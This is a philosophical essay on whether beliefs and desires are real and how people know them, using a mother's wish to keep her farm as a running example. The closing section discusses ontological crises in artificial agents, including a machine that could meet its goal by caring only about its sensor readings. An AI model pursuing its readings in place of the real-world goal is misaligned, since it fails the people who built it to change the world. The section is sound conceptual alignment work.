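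More evidence would normally settle this. We could see what she does when she knows Bob's cards. We could also examine how she reached her decision, though we would first have to know which processes in her brain were estimates of his hand.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that some rival interpretations would remain tied even if we knew all of a person's preferences. To explain behaviour, Lewis relies on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which combines the probability of each outcome with its *utility*, or how much the person values it. The preferences fix the product of the two numbers but don't always fix each number separately. The problem is illustrated by the figures below, which set the value of anything already certain at zero.

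| Interpretation of Ruth | The farm stays in the family | The barn gets a new roof |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% × 2.00 = 0.6 | 40% × 0.50 = 0.2 |
| Another | 54% × 1.11 = 0.6 | 48% × 0.42 = 0.2 |

Both interpretations can fit all of her preferences, even though on one she thinks the new roof is more likely than the farm staying in the family, and on the other she thinks it is less likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that Lewis's interpreter can't settle the matter by asking her, because he has to work out her beliefs before he can understand her answer. They argue that other versions of decision theory avoid the tie only by requiring more consistency than ordinary people have, or by using information that an interpreter couldn't get from physical facts alone.

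They assume that there is a fact about which outcome Ruth thinks more likely, and Dennett could deny this if nothing in her behaviour reflected it. The tie also casts more doubt on her beliefs than on her desires. The interpretations differ on how strongly she wants the farm kept compared with the roof, but on all of them she wants it more. Reaching that shared result depends on knowing her preferences, and Lewis says little about how to infer them from her bodily movements. For that inference we need the assumptions that exclude the anti-rational planner.

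### Ciphers with one solution

McCarthy thought that philosophers worried too much about rival interpretations. John Searle had claimed that someone could interpret a Chinese conversation as a chess game or a set of stock-market predictions, because symbols have no meaning of their own. McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, answered with the example of a simple substitution cipher, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. An English message coded this way generally has only one sensible solution if it is longer than about 20 letters.

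There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to scramble the alphabet, so it takes about 88 bits to specify one. A random letter carries 4.7 bits of information, but McCarthy estimates that a letter of written English carries only about one. Each letter of the message therefore provides about 3.7 bits, so roughly 24 letters are enough to identify the right solution.

The same thing happens with Searle's symbols. If someone decides that the character for "dog" means IBM, it has to mean IBM in the next sentence too, and reading the conversation as talk about the stock market soon stops making sense. Someone could invent a language that made this reading work, but its list of rules would become as long as the conversation.

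McCarthy extends the argument to beliefs and goals. He thinks that if one set of them explains a large and varied amount of behaviour, a substantially different set is about as unlikely to explain it as all the air in a room is to collect at one end. McCarthy had already used the comparison in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976), where he admitted that codebreakers never prove their solutions unique.

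The comparison with codebreaking is a good reply to someone who thinks that almost any interpretation can be made to fit, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. Codebreakers assume that the message is in a real language, and McCarthy's interpreter assumes that people do what they believe will achieve their goals. Without that assumption, the reversed interpretation fits however much behaviour we observe, and it doesn't grow longer as evidence accumulates because it needs only the same two minus signs.

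### How common are ties?

Dennett cites McCarthy's comparison to support his own view that radically different interpretations matter in theory but are "practically negligible" for human beings. A whole person leaves room for hardly any alternative interpretation, far less than Dennett's improved thermostat does. This is compatible with what he says about Ella, since Brown and Jones agree about most of her mind.

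The argument is stronger for beliefs than for desires. If Ruth is looking at a man with a tripod, the man is good evidence of what she believes. Her surroundings provide no comparable check on whether she wants him to leave, so we have to judge that from what she says and does, and from assumptions about how well people pursue what they want.

Once we make those assumptions, we can be fairly confident that Ruth wants to keep the farm. It is less clear whether she wants this for its own sake, as Anne thinks, or to keep the peace, as Anne's brother thinks. Anne and her brother would predict different things if the children found a way to sell without quarrelling. Anne is right if Ruth would still refuse, and her brother is right if Ruth would agree with relief. But if Ruth would hesitate for months and give a different reason each week, there may be no fact about which of them understood her.

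## Real, socially constructed or unreal: is the middle position stable?

If there may be no fact about whether Ruth keeps the farm for its own sake or to keep the peace, a sceptic can ask whether there is a fact that she wants to keep it at all. Dennett was never much attached to the label "mild realism", though it sounds like his answer. He once called his view instrumentalism, the position that a theory can be a useful tool without being true, but later regretted the word. At the end of *Real Patterns* he asks whether he is defending instrumentalism or realism, and replies that the view is clearer than either label.

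Critics found Dennett's middle position evasive, partly because his writings can be read as either affirming or denying that beliefs are real. Byrne finds hints in the 1971 paper that treating people as believers is convenient but, strictly speaking, a mistake. In 1987 Dennett described an emerging consensus among philosophers that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs, desires". In 1991 he asked whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity, and he knew that some readers considered his intermediate answer a "desperate dodge".

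Dennett's account of patterns can also be read in two ways. He says a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised, and that this link to observers suits someone "perched between" the two camps. Yet he also says a pattern is real whether or not anyone can describe it. If the link to observers matters most, Ruth's wish seems to depend on interpreters, but otherwise Dennett looks like a realist about patterns.

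### Who interprets the interpreter?

On Byrne's formulation of the view that beliefs depend on interpreters, a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would attribute that belief to them. He takes interpretivists to think we can know this just by reflecting on what belief is. The interpreter can't begin with a list of the person's beliefs, because that would make the formula trivial.

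But crediting Ruth with a belief is a judgement, so the interpreter must have beliefs of her own. If hers are real only because a second interpreter would attribute them to her, the second will need a third, and so on. Byrne compares a similar formula for ethics, on which something is morally good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it good. Although "good" appears on both sides of that formula, it still connects morality with psychology, because it is a psychological fact that an observer would make a certain judgement. The formula for belief has facts about belief on both sides, so it doesn't connect belief with anything else.

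For this reason, Byrne denies that the formula tells us what belief consists in. The formula might still be true, just as it is true that a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, though neither fact makes the other hold. But an interpretivist who accepts only that the formula is true has given up the claim that having a belief *consists* in being interpretable.

Curry responds to this problem in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)* by explaining the interpreter's ability through representations in her brain, which are not beliefs of the kind people attribute to one another. Anne's brain represents Ruth as wanting the farm kept, so nobody has to interpret Anne for her to interpret Ruth. Curry admits that this only postpones the problem, because it doesn't explain how a brain represents anything. His account also relies on inner representations, which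 many people hoped interpretivism could do without.

Dennett can stop the regress more simply. His 1981 definition mentions the most predictive interpretation, and an interpretation can be a set of sentences on paper. How well those sentences predict Ruth's behaviour doesn't depend on anybody believing them. But Byrne wouldn't call the resulting theory interpretivism, because it can do without an interpreter.

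Byrne's other objections also suggest dropping the interpreter. In one example, someone walking alone in a forest glimpses a rabbit in the long grass, thinks "a rabbit", shows no sign of having seen it, and soon forgets it. The walker certainly believed for a moment that there was a rabbit there, but an interpreter who watched the walker's every movement couldn't tell. To get this right, she would have to know what the walker would have done in other circumstances, such as reporting the rabbit to a passing hunter. No ordinary interpreter knows such things about people in general. Byrne also imagines a man with astonishing senses who believes, correctly, that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter came to observe him, he would notice and lose the belief she was meant to find.

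Interpretivists could make the weaker claim that whatever the interpreter attributes is a real belief, while allowing her to miss some. Byrne thinks this fails too. Suppose a man looks at a cup, says that there is a cup on the table and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He may think the cup is an illusion and be playing along so that the trickster won't know he has noticed. To rule this out, the interpreter again needs to know what he would have done in other circumstances. Byrne objects to making an observer's verdict part of what belief is, and stresses that none of this counts against the view that people's mental states depend on how they are disposed to behave.

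### Do norms make beliefs a matter of interpretation?

Dennett and Davidson have another reason to give interpretation a special role. They think we have to attribute beliefs that make a person mostly right and mostly consistent, and measuring a field has no such requirement. Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore attack this argument in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, beginning with Dennett's appeal to evolution. If natural selection gave people mostly true beliefs, they argue, then it is an ordinary historical fact that people have such beliefs. Selection also could not favour true beliefs in creatures that had no beliefs, so the appeal to evolution supports full realism.

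Fodor and Lepore object to the idea that most of a person's beliefs must be true simply because of what the word "belief" means. They invent *shmeliefs*, which are exactly like beliefs except that their definition doesn't require most of them to be true. People might have shmeliefs, and studying the word "belief" can't show that they don't.

Dennett also argued that without assuming rationality we couldn't predict anything. Fodor and Lepore offer three counterexamples:

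- Anyone can predict that the Moon will look larger to their friends when it is near the horizon, though psychologists aren't sure whether any reasoning produces the illusion.
- A chess player who always falls for knight forks, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, will probably fall for the next one.
- We can expect tomorrow's newspaper because the newsboy intends to bring it and people usually do what they intend. We needn't ask whether it is rational for him to bring it.

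Fodor and Lepore say that in each case we only need to know a reliable regularity. The Moon example is convincing, but it concerns how things look, not what anyone wants. The chess example is weaker, because we can't say that the player has fallen for a trap unless he is trying to win. Fodor and Lepore expect the objection that such predictions work only against a background of rationality, and they ask for an argument for it. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed interpretation provides part of one, since a player who wanted to lose and always worked against his own wishes would make the same moves. But this shows only that observers need to assume some rationality. Fodor can reply that the player's inner sentences settle what he wants, whatever observers have to assume.

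Interpretivists also disagree about which norm determines the best interpretation of a person. For Davidson, it is the one that makes the person most intelligible. For Dennett, it is the one that makes them most predictable, and for Mölder, the one that fits the community's standards. In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) argues that people use all of these norms and others, because they attribute beliefs in order to judge and influence one another as well as to predict. He cites evidence that people model the beliefs of their own group in more detail than those of outsiders. Members of collectivist cultures are also less likely than members of individualist ones to attribute abnormal beliefs to their compatriots.

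Curry's main example is a Catholic parishioner who never misses Mass and recites the creed, but admits to being "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". The deacon takes this remark to show that she doesn't believe in the resurrection. The priest thinks she does, because he regards taking part in the life of the Church as the surest sign of belief. The two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. Curry concludes that she believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model of belief but not the deacon's. If the deacon later adopts the priest's model and decides that she does believe, he will have been right both times, even though she hasn't changed.

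On this view, belief depends on the attributor but isn't a fiction. The priest would be wrong if Ruth had recited the creed only as a joke, and the deacon would be wrong if she had only been joking about her doubts. The problem arises when someone has a motive for choosing a model. A son who wanted to sell the farm could decide that people really want only what they have put in a will. By that model, he could truly say that Ruth doesn't want the farm kept. Curry can object that this is a bad model for the purpose, and that social pressure keeps people's models much alike. But he can't say that the son has described Ruth falsely, as long as the son's model still counts as a model of wanting. Dennett could say so, because the model would predict her behaviour badly.

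### Beliefs that exist but aren't real

Posłajko looks for a middle position without interpreters. In his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) he defends *minimal non-realism*, the view that beliefs exist but are not real. This sounds like a contradiction, but he uses the two words for different things. Something exists if the ordinary conditions for applying its name are met. Since we apply "believes" on the basis of what people say and do, beliefs plainly exist. To be real, a property must also be reasonably *natural*, in a sense he adapts from David Lewis. Mölder, in *Belief*, lists three marks of a natural property:

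1. The things that have it are objectively alike, so they form a natural kind.
2. It has a role in causal explanations.
3. It is suitably related to more fundamental properties, such as those of physics.

Posłajko thinks belief probably fails all three tests. Two people who believe that Poland will qualify for the World Cup may have little else in common, their belief may not cause them to cheer, and nobody has explained in physical terms what makes a belief a belief about Poland.

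Posłajko explains the first test by comparing valves with predators. Both are defined by what they do. But predators seem to share many features besides hunting, while valves come in so many types that there is little to learn about valves in general. He thinks people who share a belief are more like valves. He also compares beliefs to heads of state, who certainly exist but range from figureheads to near-dictators, and no interesting generalisation covers them all.

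A 2026 issue of the Polish journal *Studia Semiotyczne* printed replies to the book. Curry accepts the three tests but thinks beliefs pass them as *socially constructed natural kinds*. Such kinds exist because of social practices, as money does, but still support predictions and explanations. Poisons have no chemical formula in common but are a real kind because of what they do to living things. Curry thinks beliefs are likewise a real kind because of what they do for the people who attribute them.

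Posłajko anticipated this defence. The practice of attributing something can have effects even when the thing is unreal. Curry gives the example of witchcraft accusations, which got women burned although there were no witches. But he points out that with belief, unlike witchcraft, it matters whether an attribution is *true*. If Alicja bets that her friends will back Poland and is wrong about what they believe, she will probably lose her money. Her success depends on something about her friends, not just on her habit of attributing beliefs.

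Posłajko replies that Curry confuses whether a description is accurate with whether it is useful for generalising. Many people can be accurately described as heads of state, for example, but little follows from that description. Posłajko grants that he hasn't proved that beliefs aren't a natural social kind, and Curry that he has no decisive proof that they are.

Much of this dispute depends on what we want to generalise about. Dennett's test applies to the pattern in one person's behaviour, while Posłajko's applies to everyone who shares an attitude. There may be few surprising truths about everyone who wants to keep a farm, but Ruth's children can learn a great deal about her from the fact that she does. Her wish could pass Dennett's test even if wishes in general fail Posłajko's, so mild realism and minimal non-realism could both be right about her.

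Mölder agrees with most of Posłajko's view but still thinks beliefs depend on interpretation. On his account, people have the mental states that are *canonically ascribable* to them. An ascription is canonical if it fits all the evidence together coherently and wouldn't need revising, whether or not anybody actually makes it. Posłajko asks how beliefs differ from boulders. Mölder answers that once we have decided how big a boulder must be, we can tell whether something is one by measuring it, whereas applying "believes" always takes a skilled judgement that nobody could turn into a rule.

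Posłajko's objection still applies, since this may show only that beliefs are harder to recognise. Telling when a cheese is ripe may take a skill that a cheesemaker can't put into words, but her judgement doesn't make the cheese ripe. Mölder replies that having a belief is just being describable in a certain way, so a "lightweight" kind of dependence is enough. That may be so, but it is hard to see what this kind of dependence adds to the claim that the description is true.

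### What do ordinary speakers think beliefs are?

Posłajko also thinks that ordinary people take beliefs to be inner causes of behaviour, and that this is a mistake philosophers should correct. Mölder objects that whether beliefs are natural is a separate question from what people suppose about them, so there are four possible positions.

| | People take beliefs to be inner causes | People assume much less |
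|---|---|---|
| Beliefs are natural properties | Full realism, such as Fodor's | Realism, with more to beliefs than people realise |
| Beliefs are not natural properties | Posłajko's view of the present concept | Posłajko's view once people have revised the concept |

Mölder points out that Posłajko is close to eliminativism until the concept is revised, because nothing fits the present one. After the revision, he would be a realist by his own standard that the concept should match the world.

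The evidence about ordinary speakers is mixed. People say things like "she quit smoking because she believed it was hurting her health", and Posłajko thinks the simplest reading of "because" is causal. Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, replies that people also say branches break because it is windy, without supposing that there is an object called windiness. People also don't ask exactly how many beliefs someone has about a subject. She distinguishes the skill of understanding others, which infants begin to acquire before they can talk, from the sentences people use to report that understanding. On her account, philosophers mistake the grammar of those sentences for a theory of inner objects. She adds that some languages reportedly lack explicit words for belief and desire, yet their speakers deal with one another perfectly well.

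Posłajko concedes that her account describes the practice better than his book did. He still thinks people talk as if beliefs were stored inside them until the right occasion, but now says this may be peculiar to Western culture. He also admits that his view may appeal mainly to philosophers who share his starting points, including Churchland's conviction that people are making some important error about their minds.

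Komorowska-Mach and Posłajko both credit the success of folk psychology to the skill rather than to the sentences about belief, but this underrates the sentences. If Anne phones her brother, who hasn't seen their mother, Ruth, for a month, and says only that Ruth thinks the surveyor came from the council, he can predict what Ruth will ask the surveyor.

*Mental fictionalism* is another way to keep talking about beliefs without accepting that they exist. As Mölder defines it, statements about beliefs are true or false, but people don't make them to describe anything. Saying that Ruth wants the farm kept would be like telling a useful story about her. Curry and Posłajko both reject this view, and it fits Anne's telephone call badly, since her brother takes her to be reporting a fact and would complain if she were wrong. A fictionalist could answer that make-believe can follow the facts closely.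 If children agree that every tree stump is a bear, they can count the bears by counting the stumps. But the stumps are real, and Anne's story would likewise depend on a real pattern in Ruth's behaviour. Fictionalists also have to explain pretending without mentioning what the pretender believes or intends, so they face a circularity problem much like the interpretivist's.

### What hangs on the label

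Dennett, Curry, Mölder and Posłajko all allow that "Ruth wants the farm kept" can be true and that her children could be wrong about it. If the four also agreed about how she would behave, her children should expect the same behavior from her whether her desire is called "real" or "unreal".

If wanting is a natural kind, whatever psychologists discover about how wants fade or respond to money probably applies to Ruth, and her children can use it to infer more about her. If it isn't, they have to rely more on what they know about her in particular.

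The label also affects explanations. Posłajko wants people to stop treating beliefs as causes and use them only to show how an action was justified. "She rang the lawyer because she wants to keep the farm" would then show why the call made sense, but not why it happened. Mölder doubts people would have much use for such attributions, since they usually want to know why something happened.

The philosopher Piotr Kozak raises a more serious difficulty. If someone learns a rule of logic and then reasons better, it seems to be because she believes the rule is correct. Posłajko has to deny this. He says that people pick up better habits of reasoning without intending to, partly through one another's criticism, and he admits that this "might be a high price" for his view. Dennett doesn't have to deny that her belief improves her reasoning, because on his account finding a pattern that predicts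 how she will reason is already finding a cause.

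## How people know their own desires

Anne works out what her mother, Ruth, wants from what Ruth says and does. Ruth rarely needs to work out her own desires this way. If somebody asks whether she wants the farm kept, she says yes without thinking back over her calls to the lawyer, and most people would take her word over Anne's. Philosophers call this presumption in favour of what people say about their own minds *first-person authority*. It is easy to explain if a desire is an item in Ruth's head that only she can inspect, but harder if wanting something is a matter of being well interpreted as wanting it, because Ruth doesn't seem to interpret herself.

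Gilbert Ryle thought that people learn about themselves in the same way as they learn about others, and know themselves better only because they have more to observe. A man's conversation surprises his wife less than it did when they were engaged because she has spent more time with him, and he has spent even more time with himself. But a person can know that she wants a cup of tea before she has done anything to get one.

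Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, thinks Ryle was wrong to deny that people know their own desires differently from how they know other people's. But he doesn't think it helps to say that people look inward, because that doesn't explain why they should see better there than elsewhere. Saying that people don't need evidence to talk about their own desires doesn't help either, because claims made without evidence aren't usually more reliable. And if "want" had one test for oneself and another for everyone else, we might suspect that it had two meanings.

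### Three explanations

Davidson's own explanation, in an essay from 1984, starts from speech. Suppose Ruth looks at the surveyor and says, "He's from the council." The argument then runs:

1. Ruth and Anne both know that Ruth holds this sentence to be true.
2. Anyone who knows this, and also knows what Ruth means by the sentence, knows what she believes.
3. Speakers generally know what they mean, while hearers have to work it out and may get it wrong.
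4. So we can presume that Ruth knows what she believes, but we can't presume the same about Anne.

Davidson defends the third step by returning to the interpreter of an unknown language, this time considering the speaker's side. The speaker can only apply her sounds consistently to things they can both see, and the interpreter has nothing else to go on. If he can interpret her at all, her words generally mean what she intends them to mean, and it makes no sense to suppose that she usually gets them wrong.

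Davidson concentrates on belief. To adapt his argument to desire, we would have to start by assuming that Ruth knows she wants the sentence "The farm stays in the family" to be true. That is too much to assume, because her son Tom knows what "I want to stop smoking" means and may still be wrong about whether he wants to. Anne also understands nearly everything her mother says, yet Ruth's word about her own desires still counts for more than Anne's. Davidson explains why people know what they are saying they want, but not why they know that they want it.

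Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), and Akeel Bilgrami, in *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006), fill this gap with what we can call the commitment account. They think someone who sincerely declares a desire commits herself to it, which is more like making a promise than reporting a discovery. Moran's main premise is that people can settle many of their attitudes by considering the reasons for them. If a neighbour asks whether Ruth wants to lease out the lower field, she thinks about the rent and the state of the fences, not about herself. She knows what she wants once she has made up her mind, which nobody else can do for her.

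Bilgrami's premise is that a desire, in the sense that matters here, is a commitment and not a disposition. People have such a commitment if they are prepared to accept criticism for failing to live up to it and to try to do better. Tom could then be committed to stopping while he is disposed to go on. This secures his authority about his desire, but it only partly answers his daughter's question, since she also wants to know what he will do. The account also leaves out cravings and hunger, which people don't acquire by considering reasons. Moran accepts that people sometimes have to treat themselves as an observer would. His example, from Sartre, is a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop, but who finds at the gaming table that his resolution is only a fact about his past.

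Victoria McGeer argues that people make such declarations come true by regulating their behaviour to fit them, partly because others hold them to what they have said. Ruth's statements about what she wants are reliable because she helps to make them true. Tadeusz Zawidzki extends this to what people say about one another. His *mindshaping* hypothesis, as Curry summarises it, is that people coordinate largely by shaping how everybody behaves, thinks and feels, through imitation, teaching, enforcing norms and storytelling. If Ruth's parents often told her that their family doesn't sell land, they helped produce the wish that her children now predict so easily.

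Dennett gave an example of self-shaping in 1981. A man in a restaurant orders a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Nobody could have attributed such an exact desire to him before he spoke, and he probably didn't have it. He was hungry, and many lunches would have satisfied him. But he had to order something definite to get any lunch, and Dennett says that the man, being true to his word, now has an interest in getting exactly what he ordered. Dennett also imagines the demand for precision going further, with a waiter who asks a customer how many baked beans he wants.

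The diner can say with authority that he wants two eggs, although he never found a desire for two eggs inside himself. Ruth's answers could work in the same way. There may be no fact yet about whether she wants to keep the farm for its own sake or to stop her children quarrelling. If she thinks about it, says she wants to keep it for its own sake, and then lives accordingly, her answer has helped to make that true.

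Self-shaping also explains why, as Davidson notes, the special authority covers only the present. Ruth can live up to what she says she wants now, but she can't change what she wanted in 1990. The two views differ over people like Tom. Davidson holds that people never lose their special claim to be right about their attitudes, even if others sometimes prove them wrong. But if authority depends on living up to what one says, someone who never does so should gradually lose it.

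### Stockings and reasons

These explanations assume that people usually do know what they want. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson 1977) is often cited as evidence that they don't. The researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns.

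Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by considering what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an observer would. This is good evidence that people can be wrong about their reasons, but it doesn't show that the shoppers in their stocking study were wrong about which pair they had picked or about wanting good stockings. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. Davidson also holds that people have less direct authority about what their beliefs and desires cause than about the beliefs and desires themselves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that the causes of a decision are different from the process of deciding, so not knowing the causes doesn't prove that someone doesn't know the process.

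One experiment in Nisbett and Wilson's review is more relevant to desire. In 1967 Valins and Ray played sounds to people who were afraid of snakes and led them to believe they were hearing their own heartbeats. The beat sped up before electric shocks but not at pictures of snakes. These people then went nearer to a live boa constrictor than others who had heard the same sounds but thought they meant nothing. Yet when the researchers asked about their fear, their answers didn't show that it had lessened. Perhaps they had become less keen to avoid snakes without noticing, though a question about fear may also be a cruder measure than distance from a snake.

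Later evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. The homes varied in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards the participants said how much weight they had given to each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.86 when the researchers repeated the study with new sets of homes, and 0.57 for choices between real films.

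These weights measure how much somebody wants a quiet street compared with a good kitchen, so we learn more about desires from this study than from the stocking experiment. Observers who saw all the same choices and could earn money for accuracy described the weights less accurately than the choosers did. Ryle could reply that the choosers had been watching themselves for years, while the observers had seen only 100 choices. The researchers also named the nine features in advance, which made it easier for people to recognise what had influenced them.

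### Swapped faces

Nisbett and Wilson's result was about the shoppers as a group, since any one of them might have picked the right-hand pair for some other reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

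Of the 354 swaps analysed, people noticed only 46 at the time, or 13 per cent. Counting those they identified afterwards, they detected at most 26 per cent. Some participants gave reasons that could apply only to the face they were holding, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph looked solemn. Raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident and detailed as those for unswapped faces. Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. Among the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent thought they would notice such a swap.

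Detection rates in later studies vary widely. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas that people had just tasted or smelled, and they detected no more than a third of the swaps. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers, and they noticed 9 per cent of 200 swaps. Participants in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) noticed 40.5 per cent of 264 swaps. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), about a tenth of the adolescents noticed at the time, but over half did when questioned afterwards.

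That last difference suggests that some people notice the swap but don't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 41 people and 328 swapped photographs, each shown for five seconds. The participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at once, and 92 per cent at once or afterwards. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures they had said nothing about. Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment, but all ten later said they had noticed some, and nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

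This makes the low figures from other studies less convincing, but it probably doesn't explain all of them. When Johansson's participants learned about the trick, many were surprised, and some at first refused to believe it. Also, people in Grassi's photograph experiment were guessing which picture had scored higher in a competition, which needn't be the one they liked. A second experiment, with faces, again found that people noticed swaps they didn't report.

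Choice blindness is therefore strong evidence that people can sincerely invent reasons, and weaker evidence that they lose track of their choices. It tells us less about desires. Someone who glances at two strangers' faces may hardly prefer either, like Dennett's diner before he opens the menu. But Ruth would notice if the farm were replaced by a cheque. The studies of moral and political opinions are harder to dismiss, because people often care about these opinions. Wu reports that when researchers secretly reversed participants' answers, they noticed only a third to a half of the reversals at the time. Some defended the opposite of what they had said.

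The swaps can also change what people want. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people may come to like the swapped-in option more within seconds. According to Wu, reversing people's answers to political questions has even shifted how they intended to vote. McGeer and Zawidzki would expect this, since people who think they have chosen something begin to behave like someone who wants it, even when the experimenter made the choice for them.

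### When others may overrule a person

Davidson accepts that other people's evidence can overturn what somebody says about their own attitudes, because people show their attitudes in many ways and over time. For an interpretivist, what Ruth says about her wishes is part of the behaviour that an interpretation must fit, and usually the most informative part. Others may overrule her when an interpretation that treats her statement as mistaken predicts her behaviour clearly better than one that accepts it.

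A bad explanation for a desire isn't enough to show that the person lacks it. Suppose Ruth says she wants the farm kept because land is a good investment, although she has never looked up what the farm is worth. Anne can reject that reason and still believe that Ruth wants the farm kept. When Tom says he wants to stop, his daughter can check whether this helps her predict anything except that he will say it again. If it doesn't, she may conclude that he doesn't want to stop.

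People also have less authority over their past desires. In a 1970 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Bem and McConnell changed people's opinions by having them write essays against their own views. When the participants were asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions. If Ruth now says that she never wanted to leave the farm, a letter she wrote at twenty could be better evidence than her memory.

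What people say they want is sometimes more exact than the desire behind it. Suppose Ruth has asked her children not to sell the farm. She may never have considered whether that included a two-metre strip for widening the lane. The children can reasonably doubt that it did, but they should ask her before selling the strip. Her answer will normally settle the matter, even if she decides only as she gives it.

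Asking people what they want is less reliable when the question suggests an answer. Davidson observes that psychoanalysts often treat a patient's eventual recognition of an unconscious wish as the only solid evidence that the wish was there. Anne's brother might similarly persuade Ruth that all she ever wanted was peace in the family. The choice-blindness studies give us reason to be wary of her agreement, because he may have created the wish by suggesting it. What she said and did before he raised the idea is better evidence of what she wanted then.

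He might also be convinced that selling the farm would be best for her. He could be right, but that only gives him a reason to argue with her about it, not to think she is wrong about what she wants.

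## Do values about preferences keep their referent?

Ruth's children now have some idea how to find out what she wants and when to doubt her word, but the neuroscientists' map of her brain raises a stranger problem. The children hold a value about what people want, and they formed it assuming that people want things. If the best science describes only neurons, and groups of neurons don't correspond to particular wishes, that value may no longer refer to anything.

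### Ontological crises

The same thing could happen to a machine. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is defined in terms of a model of the world that it later replaces. The agent faces an *ontological crisis* if the goal has no clear meaning in the new model. For example, programmers might tell a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms in classical physics. If the machine switches to quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer define what counts as success.

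The machine could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own sensor readings, which stay the same whatever it believes about atoms. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build machines to change the world, not the readings. Ruth's children would say something similar, since they want to respect her wishes, not just feel that they have.

De Blanc suggests translating the goal instead. In one example, a robot believes that it is in a corridor with four places to stand, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched for a way to match the new places to the old ones so that each model of the corridor could reproduce the other's predictions about what the robot would see and where each move would take it. In the best match it found,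 the ends corresponded to the ends, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle place had no counterpart, so the program split it almost evenly between the old second and third. The robot should therefore still go to the right-hand end.

This result doesn't depend on the names of the places. A place counts as the right-hand end because of what the robot sees there and what happens when it moves. If the goal had instead been to stand in the old third place, the new fourth place would fully satisfy it and the middle place would half satisfy it. A goal can therefore survive a change of model but become vaguer.

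In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) argues that people face such crises too. The paper's example is a robot that collects spare change around a house, using a model of the world that contains coins, furniture and pets. A prankster replaces the model with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal doesn't apply to particles. People's everyday models treat pain as a label attached to a person, and physics has no such labels. Wei Dai thinks people cope by keeping the everyday model and using physics only for particular calculations. This might stop working if people could copy themselves or merge their minds. There may also be no principled way to translate human values, in which case nihilism could be the right response.

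LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a human example. Wei Dai considers this a mild case, because the former believer's world still contains people and ordinary objects. But a commenter on Wei Dai's essay points out that discovering something isn't real is much harder to deal with than discovering it isn't fundamental. Another commenter has no difficulty eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms. Someone whose main aim was to please God has a worse problem after losing faith. The children need to know whether Ruth's wish is real but not fundamental, as the apple is, or not real, as the former believer now thinks God is.

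### The interpretivist rescue

Interpretivists can argue that it is like an apple:

1. The value "respect what people want" refers to whatever wanting something consists in.
2. Wanting something consists in a pattern in how a person is disposed to behave.
3. People have already observed such patterns, in Ruth and in nearly everyone else.
4. No discovery about neurons can show that a pattern people have observed was never there.
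5. So no discovery about neurons can leave the value without a referent.

This argument is about whether Ruth's wish exists. It leaves open whether there is a fact about exactly what she wants (determinacy) and whether her wish gives anybody a reason to do anything (importance). The children need some degree of existence, determinacy and importance, because they can't act on a wish with no definite content and don't need to act on one that doesn't matter.

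### Did people mean something inside the head?

The obvious objection is that people used "want" to mean an inner state. If so, the pattern is a substitute for what the children cared about, and the children resemble Churchland's alchemist, who keeps only the word.

Whether this is right depends partly on how words get their referents. Pinder describes two theories. On a *descriptivist* theory, a word refers to whatever fits the descriptions people associate with it, or comes close enough. On a *causal-historical* theory, a word refers to whatever somebody originally named with it, as long as later speakers learned the word through a chain leading back to that naming.

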